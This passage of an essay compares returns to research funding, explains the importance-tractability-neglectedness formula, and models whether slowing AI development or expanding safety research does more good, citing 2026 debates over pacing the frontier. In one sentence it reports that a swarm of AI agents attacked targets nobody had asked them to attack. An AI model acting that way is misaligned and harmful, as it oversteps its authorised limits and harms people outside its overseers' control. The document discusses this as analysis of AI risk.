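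Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy, measured by percentage growth, fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Measuring absolute gains instead offsets this fall only by as much as total factor productivity rose, which was about 2.4-fold between 1947 and 2005 on Philippon's figures. Most of the fall therefore remains, whereas for chips the same change of measure turns a large fall into a huge rise because transistor numbers grew so much. Rescher's law predicts constant yearly gains from an exponentially growing research effort.

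However, total factor productivity is a poor measure of what researchers achieve. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was also higher in 1970 than in 2019, although its income per person doubled in between. Recessions and badly allocated capital affect the measure too, so the economy-wide evidence based on it is weaker for both sides.

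### Returns to larger grants

The effects of money are hard to separate from the effects of time in historical trends. A researcher today has better computers and more prior work to build on than one in 1971, but fewer easy problems left to solve. Comparing grants of different sizes at around the same time avoids much of this difficulty.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on whether funders should give large grants to a few researchers or smaller ones to many. Of these, 24 had data on how funding size relates to research performance, and most of those found that returns diminished or levelled off above a threshold that varied by field and country. Supporters of large grants argue that a team needs a critical mass of people and equipment. This is compatible with the finding because their argument concerns funding below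 the threshold.

Funders also tend to give the largest grants to the researchers they consider best, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. Finding diminishing returns despite this bias makes the result more convincing. But the evidence is concentrated, as more than half of the 92 papers are about the United States and Canada, and 44 cover medical science.

Returns may diminish more slowly as a field's whole budget grows than as a single grant grows. Doubling the size of every grant may produce little extra research, while doubling the number of grants may produce nearly twice as much if there are enough capable teams with different problems to work on. The difference is similar to that between giving $500 million to one person and dividing it among a million people.

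Neither kind of evidence transfers easily to AI research. A team that trains large models may need far more money than a biology laboratory before it can do anything useful. Also, if the price of computing halves every two years, a constant budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years. Anyone who compared AI progress only with the dollars spent would then mistake the effect of cheaper chips for the effect of funding.

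## How funders choose between small and large causes

Studies of medicine and computer chips show how returns change within one field. A donor who could support any cause has to compare returns between fields, and for most causes nobody has such data. Many effective altruists therefore use a rule of thumb, favouring problems that are important (a solution would do a lot of good), tractable (extra work makes progress) and neglected (few resources go to them already).

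The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the rule as a checklist, which gave no way to decide whether a bigger but more crowded problem should come before a smaller one. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned the checklist into a calculation in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

### How the percentages cancel

The calculation multiplies three terms:

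- Importance = good done ÷ percent of the problem solved
- Tractability = percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three terms cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a disease program has a budget of $50 million, each percent of the problem solved saves 1,000 lives, and raising the budget by 1 percent solves another 0.2 percent of the problem. One dollar is 0.000002 percent of the budget, so an extra dollar saves 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.000002 = 0.0004 lives, or one life for every $2,500. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter of the philosopher Michael Plant's thesis *Doing Good Badly* (2019), credits Cotton-Barratt with first showing how to combine the terms.

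The formula holds whether or not returns diminish. Let S be the good done by solving the whole problem and p(x) the fraction solved when the budget is x. An extra dollar does S·p′(x) of good, which equals S × x·p′(x) × 1/x. The middle term is tractability and the last is neglectedness. With logarithmic returns, x·p′(x) is the same at every budget, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the money, if the problems are otherwise alike. With linear returns, x·p′(x) is proportional to the budget and cancels neglectedness. As Plant points out, someone who knows that returns are constant doesn't need to know how much others are spending.

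80,000 Hours measures a problem's tractability by the share of the remaining problem that doubling its resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and 1 percent where it is slow. Anyone who gives a $1 million field and a $10 billion field the same tractability figure, without looking at what the money would buy, is assuming logarithmic returns.

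### Ten million dollars for either field

Suppose a funder offers $10 million to one of those two fields. The gift is 1,000 percent of the small budget and 0.1 percent of the large one. The table shows how many times as important the large problem must be for the two options to be equally good, assuming both fields have the same returns curve.

| Returns curve | Tractability of the large field, relative to the small one | Importance needed for the next dollar | Importance needed for $10 million |
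|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Power, p = 0.75 | 1,000 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Square root | 100 | 100 | 46 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10,000 | 2,400 |

With logarithmic returns, the gift does more good in the large field only if solving that field's problem would do more than 2,400 times as much good as solving the small field's. This threshold is lower than 10,000, the ratio of the two budgets, because the gift would make the small field eleven times as big, and the last dollars of the gift would achieve much less there than the first.

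Suppose a doubling of resources solves 10 percent of either problem. The gift increases the small problem's resources by 1,000 percent, which makes them eleven times as large. That is about 3.5 doublings, so the gift would solve about 35 percent of the problem. Simply multiplying percentages would give 100 percent, because it counts a 1,000 percent increase as ten doublings.

80,000 Hours scores a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten, so it can add the scores instead of multiplying. A problem with $1 million a year gets 10 points for neglectedness and one with $10 billion gets 2. The second needs 8 more points for importance and tractability combined to match the first. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when total scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. It doesn't believe that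 some problems are 10,000 times as effective to work on as others, although its scores can suggest this.

### Whether the middle terms add anything

The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that terms which cancel add no information to the formula, since one could equally multiply and divide by the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*. The algebra is correct, and a funder who already knows how much good a dollar does should ignore the formula. But a funder who doesn't know may still be able to look up a budget and estimate how much harm a disease does. Estimating each term separately also shows which estimate is a guess, usually tractability.

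In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) notes that multiplying idealised versions of the rule's terms gives expected value, but that people probably don't apply the rule this way. They may count a small budget in a cause's favour without adjusting tractability for it.

Plant adds that nobody can estimate a cause's tractability without having a specific action in mind. On his account, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known ways to reduce poverty do more good per dollar than the best known ways to limit climate change. A quick comparison can still rule out problems that are tiny, impossible to solve or certain to be solved by others. Beyond that, its reliability depends on which solutions the funder has considered, and a funder who drops a cause after missing its best solution may never reconsider that cause.

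### Budgets that reflect merit

A small budget is evidence of remaining easy opportunities only if other funders had some reason to overlook them. If all donors shared the same values, knew the facts and put each dollar where it did the most good, they would move money towards causes with higher marginal value until every funded cause had the same marginal value. With logarithmic returns, if doubling one cause's budget did 100 times as much good as doubling another's, the first would end up with 100 times the budget, and the next dollar would do equal good in both. Causes with no funding would be worse than the rest, because donors had considered and rejected them.

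Real donors are somewhere between this and choosing at random. For example, suppose that merit and fashion, varying independently, account equally for the differences between budgets when measured in doublings. A cause with a tenth of the money would then typically have about a third of the merit, so its next dollar would do about 3 times as much good instead of 10. (This treats both influences as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.)

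A funder can partly correct for this by estimating importance and tractability separately. If two causes still look equal but one gets far more money, that cause's donors may know something the funder doesn't. 80,000 Hours accepts that a cause's neglect counts in its favor only when others have bad reasons for neglecting it, but thinks society is far from efficient at doing good.

The essay against neglectedness gives an example of such inefficiency. Its author counted 76 British animal charities on Wikipedia, of which only 4 seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would consider by far the most important near-term issue in the area. But if earlier donors chose this badly, they also left good opportunities behind in crowded fields. So the case for neglected causes relies on donors choosing badly between causes but fairly well within them. In Cotton-Barratt's model,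 returns still diminished, though more slowly, when researchers worked on problems at random.

Total spending can also exaggerate how much useful work has been done. Some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it. If each side spends $50 million and they cancel each other out, the combined $100 million makes the field look more crowded, even though all the easy opportunities remain.

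### Caring more than other donors do

A better-understood reason for neglect is that the donor's values differ from society's. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* argues that if a donor cares K times as much about an outcome as society does, money spent on it should do about K times as much good, by the donor's standards, as other spending.

Suppose society values some basket of goods as much as sparing ten animals from a farm, while a donor values it as much as sparing one. If society has funded both until another dollar buys equal value in either by society's standards, the basket costs as much as sparing ten animals. A donor who spends that sum on animals therefore gets ten times as much value, by their own standards, as they would from the basket. Here K is 10 whatever the size of the animal welfare budget, so a cause can be undervalued in this sense with $10 billion or adequately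 funded with $1 million.

The argument applies only to opportunities that society is almost willing to fund. If society wouldn't consider a project, a donor caring ten times as much about the cause doesn't make it a good one. K also has to be measured against the marginal donor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still give to it. A donor who cares ten times as much as the average citizen but only twice as much as the marginal donor should expect a factor closer to two.

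80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the American government's direct spending of $8 billion a year among the main arguments against working on it. The essay replies that no entrepreneur would avoid an industry because a lot of money had just flowed into it. But an entrepreneur might well avoid one with many strong competitors, so the analogy proves little. The $8 billion weakens the case for a new donation only if it has already paid for the projects the donor would choose. If the government spent it to win votes in farming states, the best research may still be unfunded.

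### Different curves and different inputs

Two fields with the same budget can have different amounts of promising work left to do. Oesterheld separates three meanings of neglectedness: that promising work remains undone, that other people care less about the cause, and that few people or dollars go to it. The last two are easier to measure, but they matter only as signs of the first. To estimate from a budget how much work remains undone, a funder needs to know the scale and shape of the field's returns curve.

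Scale matters because big problems absorb more money before returns fall. The essay compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Suppose one field has spent $10 million and another $1 billion, but the second has 100 times as many problems at every level of difficulty. Both have solved the same share of their easy problems, so the next dollar does as much good in either. The full formula gives this result because the larger field is 100 times as important. Someone who compared only the budgets would expect the next dollar to do 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

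How much a larger budget counts against a field depends on the shape of the curve relating progress to funding. If progress follows a power function, a hundredfold increase in funding lowers the marginal value by 90 percent when the exponent is 0.5 but by only 37 percent when it is 0.9. The essay proposes estimating the exponent from a field's own history but acknowledges that this is difficult. Technology and staff change along with the budget, as they did for chips.

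A field with a large total of resources may also be short of one kind. In a numerical example from *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, output is 100 times the square root of the product of labour and capital. A malaria field has 10 units of labour and 100 of capital, while a climate field has 30 of each. The malaria field is more crowded, with 110 units in total compared with 60. Yet an extra unit of labour adds about 158 units of output in malaria and 50 in climate, while an extra unit of capital adds about 16 in malaria and 50 in climate. If a unit of output is worth the same in both fields, a scientist would add more by choosing malaria, and a donor would add more by choosing climate.

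### Problems that pay only when finished

*Against neglectedness* calls a problem clustered if progress on it yields little or nothing until the work is complete, as with eradicating an infectious disease or developing a vaccine. The essay argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to such problems, because someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones and every hour contributes equally to the result.

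That is a fair way to share credit if the total cost is known, but it doesn't show what a donor's gift will change. As with the vaccine trial, a gift that completes the funding secures the whole benefit, while one that leaves it short achieves nothing unless others give the rest. A large existing budget is then a reason to give. If eradicating any one of several diseases costs $100 million, ten donors with $10 million each should all choose the same disease, or each promise to pay only if the others do.

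Cotton-Barratt showed that expected returns can still be logarithmic when nobody knows how much a single problem will cost to solve. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving all of such a problem the same as a certainty of solving 10 percent of it. This lets the formula still apply, but the estimated chance has to account for what other donors will do.

Some fields also have increasing returns at first because they need equipment and trained people before they can produce anything. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. It also thinks any increase across a problem would happen only while its budget is very small, though problems with very small budgets are the ones the rule favours.

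Donny Feng argues that returns can keep increasing in large fields such as solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Feng worries that donors who look for neglected areas will choose geothermal power instead and miss the gains from building a whole industry around solar panels.

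The experience curve allows a rough test of one part of this argument. Suppose that costs fall by 19 percent whenever total production doubles, and that total production is about to grow sixfold. The price of a panel will then fall by about 42 percent. Buying $10 million of extra panels now slightly lowers the price for all later buyers, and if they buy as many panels as they would have anyway, they save about $4.2 million in total. This figure depends on how much growth lies ahead, not on the industry's current size. For a young technology about to grow a hundredfold, the savings would be about $7.5 million. So Feng is right that a large budget doesn't make this benefit disappear, but the benefit is greater for a younger technology if it does grow that much. The calculation leaves out grids and storage built around solar, which might still make solar the better choice.

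### Where the edge of a field lies

All these comparisons depend on agreement about what counts as the field. Adding $9 million to safety research is a 900 percent increase for a $1 million safety field but a 0.09 percent increase for a $10 billion AI field that includes safety, even though the money pays for the same researchers.

Any cause can be divided into narrower ones. *Three levels of cause prioritisation* lists malaria as a specific cause beside broad ones such as global poverty, and places bed nets under malaria. Each narrower category has a smaller budget. At the extreme, helping one particular poor person whom no charity has reached is a cause with no budget, so any gift to it is an infinite percentage increase, even if helping that person costs as much as helping anyone else. 80,000 Hours limits this problem by assuming that every cause receives at least $1 million unless a thorough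 search shows otherwise. It also warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is the same however broadly the field is defined, as long as all three terms use the same definition. Suppose an extra $10,000 for safety research does one unit of good. In the safety field this is a 1 percent increase in funding, so importance times tractability is 1 unit per percent. In the AI field it is a 0.0001 percent increase, or 10,000 units per percent. Neglectedness is 10,000 times lower in the AI field, so the good per dollar is the same.

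That holds only if the money goes to safety in both cases. If the donor gave $9 million to the AI field and it were spread in proportion to existing budgets, only about $900 would reach safety research. The gift would then really be worth less, because almost all of it would pay for other work.

Estimates go wrong when they define a field's boundary differently for different factors. Suppose again that academic work adds the equivalent of $19 million to a safety budget of $1 million. Doubling the $1 million raises the effective total by only 5 percent. 80,000 Hours would count the $1 million as direct effort and give the field a low score for tractability, which is consistent. But someone who based neglectedness on the $1 million and tractability on a doubling of all relevant work would overestimate the value of the next dollar by a factor of 20. A similar error is to base a problem's importance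 on all the harm that AI might do, but its neglectedness on the budget of one small technique for preventing that harm.

If returns are logarithmic in a field's total budget, the value of extra money also depends on how the field is defined. With the same coefficient a for both definitions, the extra $9 million is worth 2.30a in the safety field and 0.0009a in the AI field, a ratio of about 2,560. The ratio is 48 with square-root returns and 1 with linear returns.

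The break-even weight of 229 in the forum example also depends on where the boundary of general AI research is drawn. If $2 billion of the $10 billion pays for the most capable systems, and the whole $100 million cut falls on that part, the narrower field loses 5 percent of its budget instead of 1 percent. With logarithmic returns to each field, the growth in safety research is then worth more only if the narrower field carries less than 45 times the weight of safety research. With linear returns, the break-even weight stays at 0.09.

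A direct estimate of what a project costs and achieves doesn't depend on where the boundaries between fields are drawn. Neither does the argument about caring K times as much, because it compares values instead of budgets.

When a calculation needs a boundary, the budget should include all the money that competes for the same opportunities. Two charities that hand out bed nets in one district should count together, since each net from one leaves fewer families for the other to help. A diabetes clinic next door should count separately, although it also works on health. Spending that only partly overlaps can count in part, as the academic work did for safety research.

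### When a small budget is good evidence

A small budget is the strongest sign of good unfunded projects when a funder can explain it by something other than a lack of such projects. For instance, the people or animals who would benefit may be unable to pay or vote, or the field may be too new to have university departments. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors could be expected to solve the problem, and whether a research topic falls between two disciplines. A small budget is a much weaker sign in areas where well-informed donors with similar values have already looked.

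The funder also needs to identify what the next dollars would buy and check that the gift is large enough to buy it. For a $10 million gift to a field with a $1 million budget, this means finding uses for ten times what the field now spends. One excellent project that needs $500,000 would justify only $500,000 of that gift.

If the explanation is uncertain, a funder may do more good by investigating before giving. Suppose a $10 million gift to a small field has a 5 percent chance of doing 100 times as much good as the same gift to a large field, because others overlooked the small one, and would otherwise achieve nothing. Giving to the small field then has 5 times the expected value of giving to the large one. If a $100,000 study could settle the question, the funder could choose the better field in either case, which raises the expected value to about 5.9 times. If the chance is only 0.5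 percent, giving to the small field without a study is half as good as giving to the large one, but paying for the study first is still about 1.5 times as good.

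## Slowing AI development or speeding up safety research

A funder who compares malaria with animal welfare can value each budget separately, because money for one doesn't change what money for the other achieves. But spending on general AI research may change what safety research achieves. If safety researchers have to finish their work before AI becomes dangerous, faster AI progress leaves all of them less time.

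### A race against a deadline

Suppose safety researchers must complete W units of work before AI reaches a dangerous level, and they complete r units a year. AI developers are K units of progress away from that level and advance s units a year, so the time left is T = K/s years. The safety work will be finished in time if r·K/s is at least W.

If AI progress slows by a fraction d, the time left rises from T to T/(1 − d). A 1 percent slowdown therefore multiplies the time left, and the safety work done in that time, by about 1.01. Ten times as much safety research multiplies the work by 10. For example, if ten years are left and researchers complete 10 units of work a year, they would complete 100 units by the deadline. The slowdown would add about 37 days and one unit, while the tenfold increase would add 900 units.

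Proportions decide the outcome of this race even though each additional safety researcher contributes as much as the one before. The amount of safety research completed is its rate, r, multiplied by the time available, which is inversely proportional to the speed of AI progress, s, so only the ratio r/s matters. Doubling safety research therefore has the same effect as halving the speed of AI progress, regardless of what either costs. To match a tenfold increase in safety research, AI progress would have to slow by 90 percent.

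A tenfold increase is worth about 229 successive slowdowns of 1 percent, the same figure as in the forum example with logarithmic returns. Diminishing returns to money don't change this figure if they affect both fields equally. If each field's speed is proportional to its budget raised to the power p, a tenfold increase in the safety budget multiplies safety work by 10^p and a 1 percent cut in the AI budget multiplies it by (1/0.99)^p, so one increase still equals about 229 cuts. A single cut does more than the increase only if AI progress responds more than 229 times as strongly to money as safety research does.

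Nobody knows how large W is, but this uncertainty doesn't favor the slowdown either. If W is below 100, the researchers finish in time without help. The slowdown lets them finish in time only if W is between 100 and 101, while the tenfold increase is enough for any W between 100 and 1,000. In this race, the only reason to prefer the slowdown is that it costs much less.

### Ratio and difference contests

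Economists have a more general way to describe two efforts that work against each other. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning from the resources both sides commit. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two forms. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced for lobbying, side 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

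where C₁ and C₂ are the two sides' resources and m shows how strongly the outcome responds to them. In the difference form, it is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(C₂ − C₁))),

where k plays the same role as m. With equal resources, each side has an even chance in both forms.

The next table uses a safety budget of $1 million and a general AI budget of $10 billion, with m = 1 and k = 0.001. "Winning" means safety research succeeds before AI becomes dangerous.

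| | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that safety wins at present | 0.0100% | 0.00454% |
| After a tenfold increase in safety research | 0.0999% | 0.00459% |
| After a 1 percent cut in general AI research | 0.0101% | 0.00502% |
| Better option | Increase, by about 890 to 1 | Cut, by about 12 to 1 |

In the ratio form, adding a dollar to safety research does as much as cutting $10,000 from general AI research. In the difference form, adding a dollar to safety research always does as much as cutting a dollar from general AI research, so the $100 million cut has a larger effect than the $9 million increase. The chances depend on the values chosen for m and k and on the assumption that a dollar is equally effective on both sides, so they are not forecasts.

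The ratio form with m = 1 follows from the race if nobody can predict when either side will finish. Suppose that at every moment, safety researchers' chance of succeeding is proportional to their budget, and AI developers' chance of reaching the dangerous level is proportional to theirs. Then the chance that safety comes first is C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

The economist Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 which general properties lead to these formulas. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, the key property is that the outcome between any two contestants depends only on those two contestants' efforts. Together with basic requirements, such as that more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning, this gives each contestant a chance of f(e) divided by the sum of f over all contestants, where e is effort and f is an increasing function. If multiplying every effort by the same number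 never changes the chances (scale invariance), f must be a power function, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to every effort never changes them (translation invariance), f must be exponential, which gives the difference form. The same two properties separated two families of utility functions.

The two forms also treat luck differently. Jia and colleagues derive the ratio form by multiplying each side's effort by a random factor, and the difference form by adding a random amount to it. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, consider the added amount as plausible as the multiplier in some applications. In research, luck probably grows with effort, since a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments has ten times as many chances of a surprising result. That supports the ratio form, but only for work that resembles a search for discoveries.

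### Whether safety and capability are opponents

Safety research can counteract dangerous AI in at least two ways. The first is that researchers could discover a training method that makes any AI system safe. They would need to discover it only once, because developers could then use it in every system they build. The outcome then depends on whether the discovery comes in time, so the race is a good description of this case.

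But suppose that each new system needs its own inspection, that developers release 10,000 systems a year, and that the safety budget pays for one inspection a year. Subtracting inspections from releases leaves 9,999 uninspected systems. Cutting releases by 1 percent reduces that number by 100, while increasing inspections tenfold reduces it by 9. Someone who expects safety work to consist mostly of inspection and repair therefore has a good reason to compare absolute changes.

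Hirshleifer objects to the ratio form because it implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything. But a country that surrenders usually keeps something, since the victor finds it hard to locate and seize all the spoils. The objection also applies to AI, which might turn out to be safe even with no money for safety research, because developers fix many faults for commercial reasons.

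Adding a constant b to the safety budget in the ratio accounts for protection that nobody pays for as safety research. If b is $99 million, the increase raises total protection from $100 million to $109 million, or 9 percent, and is still about nine times as good as the cut. The two options tie when b is about $890 million. Above that, the cut is better, even though the outcome still depends on a ratio. The case for proportions therefore depends on AI being quite dangerous without deliberate safety research.

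In both forms, the sides want opposite outcomes, but AI developers don't want safety research to fail. In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace instead models a contest between two developers who each divide their effort between safety and capability. A developer's chance of being the first to build powerful AI depends on how much it invests in capability relative to the other, and part of each developer's safety work also protects the other.

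In one of Grace's examples, the opponent puts everything into capability, and a developer that puts everything into safety gives up a 50 percent chance of being first. Half of the developer's safety work carries over to the opponent. Unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace says the models are flawed and their results are sensitive to the numbers chosen, so they mainly show that a developer should not automatically hurry because a rival does.

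### An extra year or two

The largest recent proposal for a slowdown is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He favors slowing down now because AI has begun to help build its successors faster, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

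If three years remain, slowing AI progress by a quarter provides one extra year, since 3/(1 − 0.25) = 4, and adds a third to all safety work. Two extra years add two thirds and require a slowdown of 40 percent. Both slowdowns are much larger than 1 percent, which would provide only 11 days, but they add much less safety work than a tenfold increase in research, which would fit 30 years of work at the present rate into three years.

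Those figures are based on a constant rate of safety research, but Amodei thinks the research has become far more productive. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

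How much an extra year adds to safety research depends on why the research becomes more productive over time. Suppose researchers complete 1, 2 and 4 units of work in three successive years, 7 in total. If their output keeps doubling every year even when AI progress slows, a fourth year adds 8 units and more than doubles the total. If output instead depends on how capable the models are, slowing AI development by a quarter throughout makes each stage last a third longer and adds only about 2.3 units. Developing at full speed for three years and then pausing for one adds 4 units, because researchers spend the extra year with the most capable models.

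This last pattern supports an objection in Grace's list, that the best plan may be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and do the safety work there. For that plan to work, developers would have to recognise the dangerous level before reaching it, and then stop. They would also be exposed to any harm the nearly dangerous models could do in the meantime.

Amodei's plan to pace AI development without halting it has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that include speed limits on AI building its own successors. One limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable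 model to improve later ones. Anthropic committed to try a 14-day version.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time such rules would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates with high uncertainty. The table adds how much each delay would contribute to safety work if three years remained and researchers worked at a constant rate.

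| Change | Estimated delay | Extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| 1 percent slowdown | 11 days | 1% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 2.6% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 10 to 14% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 33 to 67% |
| Tenfold safety research | None | 900% |

The estimates for the waiting periods are of how much they delay the point at which AI can automate nearly all white-collar work, assuming the rule applies throughout the period of fastest progress. Even the longest waiting period provides less than half of the year that Amodei hopes for. Postponing a training run gains so little time because the company's other research continues.

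Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

### Work that takes time regardless of money

If ten years of safety work remained, ten times as many researchers could finish it in one year, provided they could divide the work freely, which may not be possible. Thousands of people can test the behaviour of current systems at the same time, but researchers developing a theory of how AI systems form goals might need one result before they know what to ask next.

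Suppose part of the safety research must be done in sequence and takes L years however many people help. The rest can start only when that part is complete, but it can be divided freely and would take P years at the present budget. With n times the budget, the total time is L + P/n years. If L = 2 and P = 4, the research takes six years at the present budget and 2.4 years with ten times the money, which is fast enough to meet a three-year deadline.

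If L is 3.5 instead, no budget is large enough to meet the deadline. One extra year at the present budget isn't enough either, because the work would take 7.5 years. Ten times the budget would cut that to 3.9 years, which is short enough if there is also one extra year. Time and money are complements here, so it may be a mistake to ask which matters more.

This argument supports a substantial delay better than a small one. A 1 percent slowdown provides 11 days, which is enough only for a project that would otherwise miss the deadline by 11 days or less. The argument also requires more than safety research being difficult to divide. Even if doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 7 percent, a tenfold increase raises it by 26 percent, and AI progress would have to slow by 21 percent to achieve the same.

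A fixed sequence also changes how to judge work that helps both fields. Suppose a project makes safety research 20 percent more productive but speeds up AI by 1 percent. In the simple race, the project is clearly worthwhile because it multiplies the safety work done by 1.2/1.01, or about 1.19. But if the bottleneck is a theory that takes L years, the project may shorten the deadline by 11 days without bringing the theory any closer. Many safety researchers face this problem in practice because they study models that capability research produced.

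The main reply is that AI itself could shorten the sequence, because an AI researcher might complete in a week a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year. This is possible, but the same systems would also speed up capability research, perhaps sooner than safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to gain high confidence that superintelligent AI is safe, even with help from AI.

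### Who slows down, and at what cost

One company that slows down doesn't slow the whole field. If the leader would reach the dangerous level in three years and its closest rival in three and a half, a one-year delay by the leader postpones the danger by only six months. Any further delay depends on the rival. Grace describes a simple game in which two players with ten units of value each can build AI or refrain. Building uses up one unit and has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. If nothing is destroyed, a lone builder takes all the other player's value. Each player does better by building if the other builds and by refraining if the other refrains. Both would always build if the chance of destruction were very low, and neither would if it were very high.

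Communication and trust can therefore matter as much as effort. Companies showed some agreement in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman as agreeing with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier." It also reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake the United States.

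Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Export controls may make a slowdown safer for the United States but make Chinese cooperation less likely, so the two parts of Amodei's plan partly conflict.

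Past restraint is some evidence that slowing a valuable technology is possible. Grace lists nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic engineering among the technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. Excessive caution can also do harm. In another of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A tenfold increase in safety research doesn't cause this kind of harm unless it takes researchers and computing power away from useful work.

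Amodei concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also accelerates AI development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing draws others into the race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are not good enough to make this worthwhile. In the simple race, leading the field helps only if it raises the field's safety work by a larger percentage than it raises the speed of AI development.

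### Separate exponents for growth and safety

Economists who study catastrophic risk usually replace the single deadline with a hazard rate, the chance per year or month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the hazard is proportional to C^ε·H^(−β), where C is consumption and H is the amount of "safety goods". The elasticity ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

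If the two AI budgets replace C and H and both exponents are 1, ten times as much safety research lowers the hazard by 90 percent, while a 1 percent cut in general AI research lowers it by 1 percent. The cut lowers the hazard more only if ε is more than 229 times β.

A later version of the model gives the opposite answer. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains, it replaces safety goods with the share of output that society withholds from consumption to reduce risk. The hazard is then proportional to C^ε·x^β, where x is the remaining share. In the forum example, increasing safety research tenfold lowers x only from 99.99 to 99.90 percent. If both exponents are 1, the hazard falls by 0.09 percent, so the 1 percent cut reduces it about 11 times as much.

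The two versions differ most when safety spending is close to zero. In the first, the hazard grows without limit as safety spending approaches zero, so the first dollars are extremely valuable. In the second, the hazard stays finite, as Hirshleifer wanted for a side that commits nothing. The answer therefore depends far more on what is assumed about a world without safety research than on moderate changes in the exponents.

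Hazard models also provide an argument against slowing down. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower total risk because the world spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 1 percent a year, spending ten years there is about twice as risky as spending five. Progress also makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews models that give the same result, and adds that the shift towards safety is larger when the marginal value of consumption falls faster.

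A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. But some danger comes from each advance rather than from time spent at one level of technology. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster progress leaves this danger unchanged if it only brings the same experiments forward, and increases it if the hazard per year rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the hazard per year, the same progress takes half as long but carries twice the risk.

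Their argument concerns faster technology in general, so it doesn't refute a plan to slow AI while safety research continues. It does mean that the delay carries a risk of its own. If present AI systems carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, an extra year has to lower the later risk by more than about one percentage point to be worthwhile on safety grounds alone.

### Where the computing power comes from

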